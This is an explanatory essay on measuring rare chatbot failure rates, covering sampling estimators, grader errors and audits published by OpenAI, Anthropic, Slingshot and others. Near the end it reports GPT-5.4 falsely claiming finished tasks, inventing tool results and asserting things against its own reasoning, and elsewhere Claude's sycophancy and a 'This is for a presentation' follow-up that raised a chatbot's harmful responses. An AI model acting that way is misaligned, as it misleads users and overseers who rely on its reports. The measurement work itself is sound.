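For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched about 1.5 million English messages that people had sent to chatbots in 2023, mostly on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. They looked for hostility towards the chatbot using lists of text patterns in eight categories. The category for hatred of a group matched 0.010 per cent of the messages, or about 150.

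They then had a language model check 76 of these matches, under rules that excluded quotations, fiction, translation requests and similar material. It found only one case of hateful speech aimed at the chatbot, a precision of 1.3 per cent. Their adjusted estimate of the true rate was 0.0002 per cent, or about three messages. They called the category "essentially measurement noise" and left it out of their interpretation.

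The filter wrongly flagged only about one message in 10,000, so its specificity was about 99.99 per cent. That would be excellent in most uses, but real cases were so much rarer that nearly all the flagged messages were false alarms. These were users' messages, so they don't show how often chatbots misbehave. But a company that counted matches in its chatbot's responses without checking them could also mistake false alarms for real cases, which would make its chatbot look worse than it was.

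The mistakes also changed which category looked most common. Before the check, profanity ranked first at 0.79 per cent of messages, followed by attempts to override the chatbot's instructions at 0.43 per cent. But only 11.5 per cent of the profanity matches were genuine, compared with 82.4 per cent of the override matches. After adjustment, attempted overrides ranked first at 0.35 per cent, and profanity fell to roughly 0.09 per cent. A company's list of its chatbot's most common failures, such as the one Snap gave, may need the same check.

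The flagged messages were also far from independent. About 37 per cent exactly repeated an earlier one, because users had copied prompts from each other. Each copy is a real message and belongs in the rate, but a range calculated as if the copies were independent will be too narrow.

### Counting only confirmed failures

If people check every flag and dismiss the false alarms, specificity stops mattering, but missed violations now bias the rate downwards. Assuming that the human reviewers make no mistakes, the company reports

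confirmed rate = sensitivity × p

Suppose the true rate is 0.02 per cent and the grader catches half of the violations. A million responses contain 200 violations, the grader flags 100 of them, and the reviewers confirm all 100. The company reports 0.01 per cent, half the true rate. It would report the same rate if the true rate were 0.1 per cent and the grader caught only a tenth of the violations.

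To tell these two cases apart, people have to read some of the responses that the grader passed. In the first case, the 100 missed violations are spread among about 999,000 unflagged responses, so reading 30,000 of those would turn up three on average. If the reviewers read 30,000 and found none, the company could say that missed violations were below 0.01 per cent and the total was therefore below about 0.02 per cent. This would be much more informative than the confirmed rate alone.

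Zeng and colleagues made a very small check of this kind. They examined 29 messages that neither their patterns nor a separate moderation classifier had flagged, and found that four (13.8 per cent, with a range of 5.5 to 30.6 per cent) should have counted as some form of mistreatment. The two detectors together had flagged 4.96 per cent of all messages. If the 29 were typical of unflagged messages, the detectors missed more messages than they flagged, even at the bottom of the range. The sample is too small to establish how many they missed, but it gives reason to doubt that they caught most of the mistreatment.

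### Reading the risky responses more often

A company that samples risky responses more heavily has to correct for this when it calculates the rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses, of which 100 break the rules, so the true rate is 0.01 per cent. A screener marks 10,000 of them as risky, including 80 of the violations. The other 20 violations are among the 990,000 unmarked responses. Reviewers can read 10,000 responses, and the company draws 5,000 from each group. A marked response therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of selection, and an unmarked one has a 1 in 198 chance.

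Suppose the reviewers find 40 violations, all in the risky group. Dividing 40 by the 10,000 responses they read would give a rate of 0.4 per cent, which is 50 times too high. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator instead counts each violation as one divided by its chance of selection. That chance is one in two for the risky group, so the 40 violations count as 80, and the estimated rate is 0.008 per cent.

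The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator serves the same purpose when software draws responses one at a time and may draw the same one twice. It divides each violation by its chance of selection on a single draw, then averages over all the draws. If half of the 10,000 draws go to the risky group, each risky response has a 1 in 20,000 chance of selection on each draw. Forty violations then give an estimate of 40 × 20,000 ÷ 10,000, which is again 80.

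Over many repeated samples, either estimator averages the true 100 violations, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. In nine samples out of ten, the reviewers find no violations in the ordinary group, and the estimate is typically around 0.008 per cent, a fifth too low. In most of the rest, they find exactly one, which counts as 198 violations and raises the estimate to about 0.028 per cent.

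The usual formula for the range also fails here. If the reviewers find no violations in the ordinary group, the formula treats that group as certain to contain none. But by the rule of three, 5,000 clean responses are compatible with a rate of up to 0.06 per cent, or nearly 600 violations among the 990,000. So even if the company found 40 violations and estimated a rate of 0.008 per cent, it could not rule out a true rate several times as high.

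Liu describes the same difficulty at YouTube. Sampling risky videos more heavily leaves even fewer violations in the sample from the low-risk groups, and the standard range comes out too narrow. In his simulations, the stratified Wilson interval, a range designed for samples divided into groups, worked well. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for Waymo's self-driving cars, where the events are also rare and the samples are also weighted.

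#### How far to tilt the sample

Liu also works out how much more heavily to sample risky items. The sampling rate should be proportional to the square root of the expected violation rate, so a group with 100 times as many violations per item should be sampled at ten times the rate. In the invented example, violations are about 400 times as common in the risky group, so the company should sample that group at about 20 times the ordinary rate. It used 99 times. Using Liu's rule with the same 10,000 readings would reduce the typical error from about 63 violations to about 52. With a simple random sample, it would be about 100.

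Liu suggests choosing between 10 and 50 per cent of the sample at random, regardless of the screener's score, in case the screener misjudges the risk. This limits how much any single violation can count.

#### Pinterest's system

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues write that it weights each item by its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, with a small constant added to the score so that every item can be selected. For each item, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides the number's negative logarithm by the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, so it can process billions of views without storing them all. A language model labels the selected items, and the system corrects for their unequal chances of selection with estimators of the kind described above.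 A chatbot company could do the same without the view counts, since each response has one reader.

In production, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. But a simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows that a weighted sample can contain many violations and still give an imprecise estimate. At a true rate of about 0.5 per cent, weighting items by their score narrowed the 95 per cent range by about 46 per cent. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20 per cent of the sample, but the range became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few items with very large correction factors determined the result.

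The method also works fairly well when the screener gets worse. When the simulated risk score became much less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the true value, though the range widened by 63 per cent. This is a major advantage over counting only flagged responses, where a worse screener would lower the reported rate.

Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in the three policy areas the paper describes. This lets it detect a relative change of 5 to 6.5 per cent in the rate from one week to the next. The company keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system would work at a rate of 0.01 per cent.

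Dobi and colleagues write that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in subject matter cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does. Labelling more items does little to fix either problem. When the rate rises unexpectedly, they also relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to specialists before trusting the rise, because false alarms tend to push a low rate upwards. This is sensible, but a company that checked only the rises would miss any labelling errors that lowered the rate.

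### Error rates that change with the conversations

A grader judges some kinds of conversation better than others, so its overall sensitivity and specificity can change when users start asking about different topics, even if the grader stays the same.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a chatbot's responses concern violent subjects. The grader wrongly flags one in 100 of these and one in 10,000 of the others, so its overall false-alarm rate is about 0.02 per cent. The company measures this rate carefully and uses it in the Rogan-Gladen correction. The next month, schools teach the Second World War and the share of violent subjects rises to 3 per cent. The true violation rate is still 0.01 per cent and the grader still catches 90 per cent of violations, but the false-alarm rate has doubled to about 0.04 per cent. Because the company still uses the old false-alarm rate, it reports a violation rate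 of about 0.032 per cent and concludes that violations have tripled. If the share of violent subjects had fallen to 0.5 per cent instead, the company would have reported about 0.0045 per cent and concluded that its chatbot had improved.

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that standard corrections fail under shifts of this kind. They propose multicalibration, which requires a classifier's scores to be right within many groups as well as on average. For example, of the short responses that the classifier gives a 10 per cent chance of being violations, a tenth should be violations, and the same should hold for long responses, Spanish ones and those about war. The company can then estimate the number of violations by adding up the scores, whatever mix of conversations it has that month.

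In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also reduced bias considerably in two real applications, one estimating employment across US states and the other using a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Neither involved an outcome as rare as 0.01 per cent. The labelled data also have to cover the ways the conversations may change. A company that had never labelled Spanish conversations could not correct for a sudden increase in them.

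Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains unbiased when the test data differ from the data used to measure the grader. This seems to contradict the conclusion above, but their result assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is actually right or wrong. That would be true if the new conversations differed only in having more violations of the same sort. It is false in the example of the lessons about the war, because the subject also affects the errors.

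*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that every correction of this kind relies on something staying the same between the two sets of data. Rogan-Gladen relies on stable error rates, and multicalibration relies on a stable link between what a conversation looks like and whether it breaks the rules. If users find a new way to get forbidden answers that look innocent, both methods can fail.

The grader's error rates can also differ between chatbots. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. He scored each grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, and one comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models ranked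 the worse model higher with high confidence. A company takes the same risk if it measures its grader's error rates on an old chatbot and relies on them to announce that a new one breaks fewer rules, although exam answers are not chat and the graders in this study were poor.

Correcting an estimate can make it less accurate. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a database meet a given description, tested a standard adjustment for changes in the underlying rate. For the descriptions with the lowest estimated rates, the counts added up to 1.09 times the true total before the correction and 0.05 times the true total after it.

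Pinterest has tested how well a single calibration works across many uses. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report that in about 300 checks, the calibration's 95 per cent range contained the separately measured rate 92 per cent of the time, close to the intended 95. But in one experiment, Pinterest removed high-scoring items from a category and then used the same scores to estimate how much less of that category people saw. The calibrated estimate was a 27 per cent reduction, while direct labelling of samples gave 19 per cent. The gap may be partly chance, but it is what one would expect if items that escape a filter are worse than their scores suggest. A chatbot company that filters responses with a classifier and then measures the improvement with the same classifier could overstate its success in this way.

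The safest course is to keep measuring the grader's errors on current traffic, as Pinterest does by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. When a failure occurs in only 0.01 per cent of responses, this measures the grader's specificity much better than its sensitivity. A company that checks 1,000 random responses a day can count false alarms among about 365,000 acceptable responses a year, but it has only about 36 violations from which to estimate how many the grader misses.

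## Rates and audits that companies have published

A chatbot can mishandle a conversation about suicide only if a user starts one. The rate of such failures therefore depends on two numbers:

share of all responses that fail = share of responses given to users at risk × conditional failure rate

The share of responses given to users at risk depends mostly on who uses the chatbot, while the conditional failure rate measures how often the chatbot breaks the rules in those responses. Readers can easily confuse the two because companies publish both as percentages, sometimes on the same page.

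### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency or of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

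None of these figures is a failure rate. OpenAI's 0.01 per cent for psychosis or mania equals Snap's figure for My AI, but Snap counted bad responses, while OpenAI counted messages that suggested illness. OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many of those messages ChatGPT responded to well.

As in the invented log of ten conversations, counting by user gives higher figures than counting by message. OpenAI also defined the two suicide figures differently. For users, it counted only explicit signs of planning or intent, but for messages it also counted implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one figure by the other would not show how many such messages a suicidal user sends. The rows can't be added up either, since one person may show signs of several problems.

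The figures also depend heavily on the detector. As OpenAI notes, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the cases are this rare. If its detector wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, it would find signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 per cent of messages even if no user had either. The detector would also miss people who hide their symptoms. OpenAI did not publish the detector's precision or recall (sensitivity).

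OpenAI also warned that its estimates may "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that they may not be comparable with later ones. If OpenAI reports next year that a higher share of messages, say 0.08 per cent, suggest suicidal thoughts, readers will not know whether more users are in trouble or the detector has improved. OpenAI could settle this by running the old and new detectors on the same month of conversations and publishing both results.

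In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) estimated that about one in 300 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. This is higher than any of OpenAI's figures, but it counts conversations instead of users or messages and covers more kinds of trouble, so it doesn't show that Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

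### Improvements without a starting rate

OpenAI published only relative changes in how often ChatGPT failed in live traffic. Compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025, an updated version failed to comply fully with OpenAI's guidelines 65 per cent less often in difficult conversations about mental health, and about 80 per cent less often in conversations that raised concerns about emotional reliance. OpenAI also reported a 65 per cent reduction in such failures in conversations about suicide and self-harm as it introduced the new model and other safeguards.

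OpenAI did not say what the rates had been before the reduction. A 65 per cent reduction from 40 per cent would leave 14 per cent, or about one response in seven, still falling short. The same reduction from 1 per cent would leave about one in 290.

Companies have a reasonable statistical argument for publishing the percentage reduction. Harmless exchanges that the detector wrongly includes lower the measured rate, but they may lower it by the same proportion before and after an update. If they halve both rates, a fall from 20 to 7 per cent is measured as a fall from 10 to 3.5 per cent, which is still a 65 per cent reduction.

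Comparing rates before and after the update works only if the detector lets in the same proportion of harmless exchanges both times and the grader judges the responses correctly. If the grader wrongly failed 5 per cent of the good responses to suicidal users, a true reduction of 65 per cent would look like about 51 per cent.

OpenAI's measured rates could also be too low, because it used its written guides to sensitive conversations both to teach the model and to track its performance. If a guide omits some kind of harm, training won't correct it and the measurement won't detect it. The model may also have learned to write responses that satisfy the guide without being much better for the user.

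OpenAI's standard is also stricter than Snap's. A kind and sensible response that left out a helpline might not "fully comply", so a high starting rate would not necessarily have meant that ChatGPT endangered many people. OpenAI could have made this clear by publishing the rate with a breakdown by severity.

It did publish absolute scores for its test sets, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The last two columns below compare the fall in failures on each test with the fall in live traffic:

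| Subject | Earlier GPT-5, compliant | Updated GPT-5, compliant | Fall in failures, test | Fall in failures, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27 per cent | 92 per cent | 89 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77 per cent | 91 per cent | 61 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Emotional reliance | 50 per cent | 97 per cent | 94 per cent | about 80 per cent |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The earlier model's 73 per cent failure rate on the mental health test therefore can't be used as the missing starting rate for live traffic. Failures became about nine times rarer on that test, but only about three times rarer in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the two reductions are nearly the same.

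Clinicians also compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older one, on difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from the updated model, depending on the subject, though they often disagreed about individual responses. OpenAI again left out the starting rates, and these reductions can't be compared with the 65 per cent figure because they are measured against a different model.

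In 2026, Williams and colleagues measured absolute failure rates by category in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models.

In November 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI reported that its chatbot Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors than its predecessor on a sample of real queries from users looking for information. VentureBeat gives the rates as 12.09 per cent before and 4.22 per cent after. That is a reduction of about 65 per cent, but without the starting rate, readers could not tell from that percentage how common errors still are. These rates measure factual accuracy, not how often Grok breaks content rules. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) gives results for rule-breaking requests, but they come from an internal test set rather than a sample of live traffic.

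#### Claude and suicidal users

Anthropic's published results on suicide and self-harm also come from tests. In December 2025 Anthropic reported how often Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model, responded appropriately in each of three:

- 98.6 per cent of the time to single messages that showed a clear risk;
- in 86 per cent of longer test scenarios;
- 91 per cent of the time when it had to continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly.

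The same model's failure rate is 1.4, 14 or 9 per cent, depending on the test. Publishing only the single-message result would make the chatbot look ten times as safe as publishing only the result from the longer scenarios. Anthropic first reported the 91 per cent score as 70 per cent before correcting it, according to a copy of the post, *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025).

These rates come from tests, not from live use of Claude. Anthropic tested the models without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the live product, which include guidance on sensitive conversations. The live product also has a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with crisis lines. Users may therefore get better help than the tests suggest, but Anthropic gave no live failure rate to confirm this.

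Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests, which Snap's definition of a non-conforming response leaves out. Its Opus 4.5 model refused 0.075 per cent of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would rarely break a content rule, but it would fail many people who needed to talk.

### Three failures in 20,000 conversations

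Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has published a much fuller account of failures in live use. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues audited 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. They looked for users who brought up suicide or self-injury and received no crisis resources, such as the number of the US crisis line, 988.

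Slingshot's chatbot, Ash, has two safeguards. The company trained the chatbot to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads users' messages and displays a banner when it detects a risk. A conversation counted as a failure only if neither safeguard provided help.

A grader read each conversation four times. If it flagged a conversation that the classifier had already caught, the researchers counted that as a success. Two psychologists read the other flagged conversations, and a third resolved their disagreements.

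| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed suicide or self-injury risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The number of flagged conversations fell by more than half from September to December, mostly because the rule changed. In September, a conversation went to the psychologists for review if the grader flagged it in any of its four readings. In December, the grader had to flag it in at least three readings, because the psychologists could not keep up with the false alarms. Under the December rule, September would have had 258 flagged conversations instead of 576.

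All three failures involved self-injury. One user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of a conversation. Another promised Ash that they would contact a person, but Ash did not suggest a hotline until two conversations later. The third had received crisis resources a week earlier and left warm feedback saying the urge to cut had gone away. Some clinicians might excuse one or more of these cases, but the researchers counted all three as failures.

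#### Choosing a denominator

Stamatis and colleagues report three failures among 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38 per cent. The 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, as well as the extra conversations that the looser rule flagged in September, so this is not strictly a conditional failure rate. Applying the December rule to both months would leave 482 flagged conversations and the same three failures, or 0.62 per cent.

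A true conditional rate would use only the conversations in which someone was at risk. The psychologists confirmed 80 of these, and 3 out of 80 is 3.75 per cent. But this overstates Ash's rate, because it leaves out every risky conversation the classifier caught. Nobody checked how many of the 456 conversations it flagged involved real risk.

Clinicians also read a separate random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without knowing what the grader or the classifier had decided. They found six that involved suicide or self-injury, or 1 per cent. If that holds for all 20,000, about 200 people were at risk, counting one per conversation, and three failures make a rough conditional rate of 1.5 per cent. Because the clinicians found only six cases, the total number of such conversations could be as high as about 430, and it can't be lower than the 80 already confirmed. The conditional rate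 could therefore be anything from 0.7 to 3.75 per cent, before allowing for failures that the audit missed.

| Failures | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015 per cent |
| 3 | 800 flagged conversations | 0.38 per cent |
| 3 | about 200 risky conversations (estimated) | about 1.5 per cent |
| 3 | 80 risky conversations missed by the classifier | 3.75 per cent |
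| 0 | 600 random conversations | below 0.50 per cent |

The highest rate is 250 times the lowest, and both come from the same three conversations.

#### Missed failures

The grader may have missed some failures, so Stamatis and colleagues adjust the 0.015 per cent rate. In the random sample, the grader caught all six risky conversations, a sensitivity of 100 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 54 to 100 per cent. If the grader caught only 54 per cent of failures, the three found would imply about 5.5 in total. They therefore estimate that failures occur in 0.015 to 0.028 per cent of all conversations.

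That range is too narrow because it treats the count of three as exact. Another 20,000 conversations with the same chatbot could easily have produced one failure or eight. If the audit's sample happened to contain unusually few failures and the sensitivity was at the bottom of its range, the true rate could be about 0.08 per cent.

The grader's sensitivity may also be lower for failures than for risky conversations in general. Ash offered crisis resources in all six conversations used to test the grader, so the test included only risks that Ash could detect. Failures are more likely when users speak indirectly, and those conversations are also harder to grade. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger. The classifier missed later messages written only in this code, although Ash interpreted them correctly. If Ash had not, the grader might well have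 missed the conversation too.

The random sample avoids this problem because people read every conversation in it. They found no failures in 600 conversations, which gives an upper bound of 0.50 per cent on the failure rate by the rule of three. But this bound can be almost useless for judging how well a chatbot protects users at risk. Only about 1 per cent of the conversations involved a risk, so a failure rate of 0.50 per cent would mean that Ash failed in half of them. Based on the six risky conversations alone, the failure rate among such conversations could be as high as 39 per cent.

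#### The same chatbot on a test

Stamatis and colleagues also gave Ash 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They ran each prompt 100 times, and a grader judged 6.2 per cent of the responses harmful. When they followed up with "This is for a presentation", the rate rose to 12.3 per cent. For self-harm and suicide alone, it rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent.

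The 6.2 per cent is about 400 times the audit's 0.015 per cent, but the two figures do not contradict each other. The test used provocative prompts, left out the classifier and its banner and, more importantly, counted harmful information, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. If Ash had given a user the 988 number and then advice on hiding an eating disorder, the conversation would have passed the audit. The researchers caution that judging safety only by whether a response includes a hotline can mislead. They did not grade the 20,000 real conversations for harmful information, so its rate in live use is unknown.

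Tests can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. On two other test sets in the same study, Ash and the general-purpose models it was compared with responded safely nearly every time, but one of those models, GPT-5.1, had given harmful responses to 52 per cent of the campaign group's prompts.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, the company that makes Ash, and a fifth received some research funding from it. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The transcripts are confidential for good reason, so outsiders have to trust the labels. But the authors published the count at each stage, the rule change and a description of every failure, so readers can recalculate the rates and challenge the choice of denominator. Snap's post did not include enough information to do either.

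### How serious a failure has to be

Many harmful responses fall between clearly acceptable and clearly forbidden. A chatbot may encourage a user's suspicion about a colleague, or agree that a government is spying on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore used a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe) to study 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

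They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which is the potential for a conversation to leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. For false beliefs, a mild case might be Claude leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected, a moderate case might be Claude supporting a questionable belief, and a severe case might be Claude confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information.

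Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for moral judgements and personal decisions were lower but still above 0.01 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the cut-off used. The researchers' analysis of false beliefs covers 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, about 0.5 per cent of the sample and more than six times the severe rate.

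These rates describe the effects a conversation could have on someone. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They regard both figures as lower bounds, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back to tell it.

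#### Checking the grader and the screener

To check the grader, Claude Opus 4.5, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The grader's ratings matched the person's in 74 per cent of the 350 cases and were within one level in 96 per cent. One-level errors are minor for most purposes, but they matter when a rate depends on the line between moderate and severe. Conversations with a moderate potential for false beliefs outnumber severe ones by about five to one. If the grader wrongly rated 5 per cent of the moderate ones as severe, the severe rate would rise by about a quarter.

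A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened the conversations and passed 110,233 of them, or 7.35 per cent, to the grader. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intentions, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower those users. The published rates therefore exclude any help Claude gave them.

Sharma and colleagues measured how many cases this screener missed, a figure companies seldom publish. They ran both the screener and the full grader on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screener dropped 11.7 per cent of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and 12.07 per cent when the count included related signs such as vulnerability. If it dropped 12 per cent of such cases in live traffic too, the true rates would be about 14 per cent higher than the published ones. The correction should be smaller for severe cases, because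 the screener dropped milder cases more often.

The correction may not apply to ordinary traffic. The screener passed 21.6 per cent of the rated conversations but only 7.35 per cent of the live ones, so the two sets were very different. The test also treated the grader's labels as correct, so it could not reveal cases that both models missed. Still, a loss of about one in eight would be modest compared with the other uncertainties in such a rate.

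#### What people talk about, and what they like

The rate also depends on the subject. Disempowerment potential was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. If more programmers started using Claude, its overall rate would fall even if it treated users the same way as before.

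Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Likewise, the third Ash user praised a conversation that the researchers counted as a failure.

### Rates for particular kinds of conversation

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), also from Anthropic, measured sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or praise, in live traffic. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered for unique users so that heavy users did not dominate, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people were asking what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of those 38,000.

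Claude gave overly agreeable responses in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, which a reader could not tell from the 9 per cent figure alone. Sycophantic guidance made up about 0.5 per cent of all 639,000 conversations. These percentages can all be correct, but the 25 per cent figure is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to ask Claude about their marriage.

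Anthropic also found sycophancy in 18 per cent of conversations where users pushed back, against 9 per cent where they did not. This suggests that pushback is a cause of sycophancy, and Anthropic used the finding to write training examples for its next models. An automated grader labelled the conversations, and Anthropic warns that it may have mislabelled some. Staff checked by hand a small number that users had given permission to review.

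Live failure rates can be much higher when the rules are complicated. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) includes an audit of 1,000 real exchanges with an unnamed company's chatbots, in which 17.4 per cent of responses were wrong. The error rate was 2.2 per cent when no clear company policy applied, 9.4 per cent when one did, and 29 per cent when the response had to satisfy several at once. These errors are not necessarily dangerous, and the company's customers may have little in common with people who chat to My AI about films and pets. But a chatbot that rarely has to apply difficult rules will have a low error rate even if it applies them badly.

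Google's May 2024 post *AI Overviews* reported a content violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, a rate about 700 times lower than Snap's 0.01 per cent. The figure covers the summaries that Google's search engine writes above its results, not a chatbot's responses. By the rule of three, a random sample would need 21 million queries with no violations to support such a claim, far more than people could read. Google may have used software to search for violations. It may instead have counted only those that came to its attention, as the post mentions monitoring "feedback and external reports" just before giving the figure. In that case, the true rate could be much higher.

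Google's denominator also differs from Snap's. If "unique queries" means Google counted each distinct query once, a harmful summary for a popular question would count as one violation, however many people read it. Meta and YouTube, by contrast, count every view when they measure violations in posts and videos.

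## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A company can measure a live failure rate only after users have received the bad responses. Companies can test a model before release, but the scores are a poor guide to how often a failure will happen in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting the live rate before release. The unreleased model is given the openings of real conversations between users and an older model, and graders judge what it writes next. Williams and colleagues tested the method on four GPT-5 models, using 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 categories of failure.

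### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes a response to the message.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list.
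4. The researchers freeze the grader's instructions for each category. The share of new responses that the grader fails is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label a sample of live conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

For example, a user might ask GPT-5.2 for help with a polite complaint to a neighbour and, a few messages later, ask for something more threatening, which GPT-5.2 refuses to write. In the replay, GPT-5.4 receives the same messages, including GPT-5.2's earlier responses, and writes its own response to the last request. If it writes a threat, the forecast for harassment goes up, but no user receives the threat.

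The old model wrote the earlier responses, so the replay can't show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had written them. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

A forecast can also match the live rate even if the grader is poor, because a grader that misses half of all violations in both the replay and live use will halve both measured rates.

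### GPT-5.4's rates in live use

The table gives results for the 11 categories of disallowed content. The first three columns of figures are failures per 100,000 responses, so Snap's 0.01 per cent would appear as 10. The last column comes from the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the document about the model's safety tests that OpenAI published when it released the model.

| Category | GPT-5.4, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, failures on difficult prompts |
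|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 6.7 per cent |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 21.0 per cent |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 5.7 per cent |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | – |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 2.9 per cent |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 16.9 per cent |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 per cent |
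| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 per cent |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | – |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 per cent |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 per cent |

Only three of the 11 live rates are below 10. The overall rate is uncertain because some responses may have failed in several categories, but it must be between 0.11 per cent, the rate for sexual content alone, and 0.31 per cent, the sum of all 11 rates. That is 11 to 31 times Snap's first figure for My AI, but below the 0.5 per cent implied by Snap's second figure.

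The rules, the users and the method of counting were all different, so Snap's lower rate doesn't show that My AI was safer than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 is a much newer model, and OpenAI had a language model read every sampled response. Its much higher rate therefore makes it more likely that Snap's 0.01 per cent came from a narrow standard or from a method that missed many failures.

Even with 700,000 conversations, the rarest categories contain few cases. The self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 26 responses, with a 95 per cent range of about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.1 falls within that range, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

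The other nine categories mostly concern misleading the user, and some of these failures were more common than any kind of disallowed content. Per 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 presented something as true against its own reasoning (322 times), falsely claimed to have finished a task (259), presented uncertain information as certain (247), and misstated or invented tool results (207). A check based only on Snap's list of forbidden subjects would miss nearly all of these failures.

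### Why the difficult prompts give such different rates

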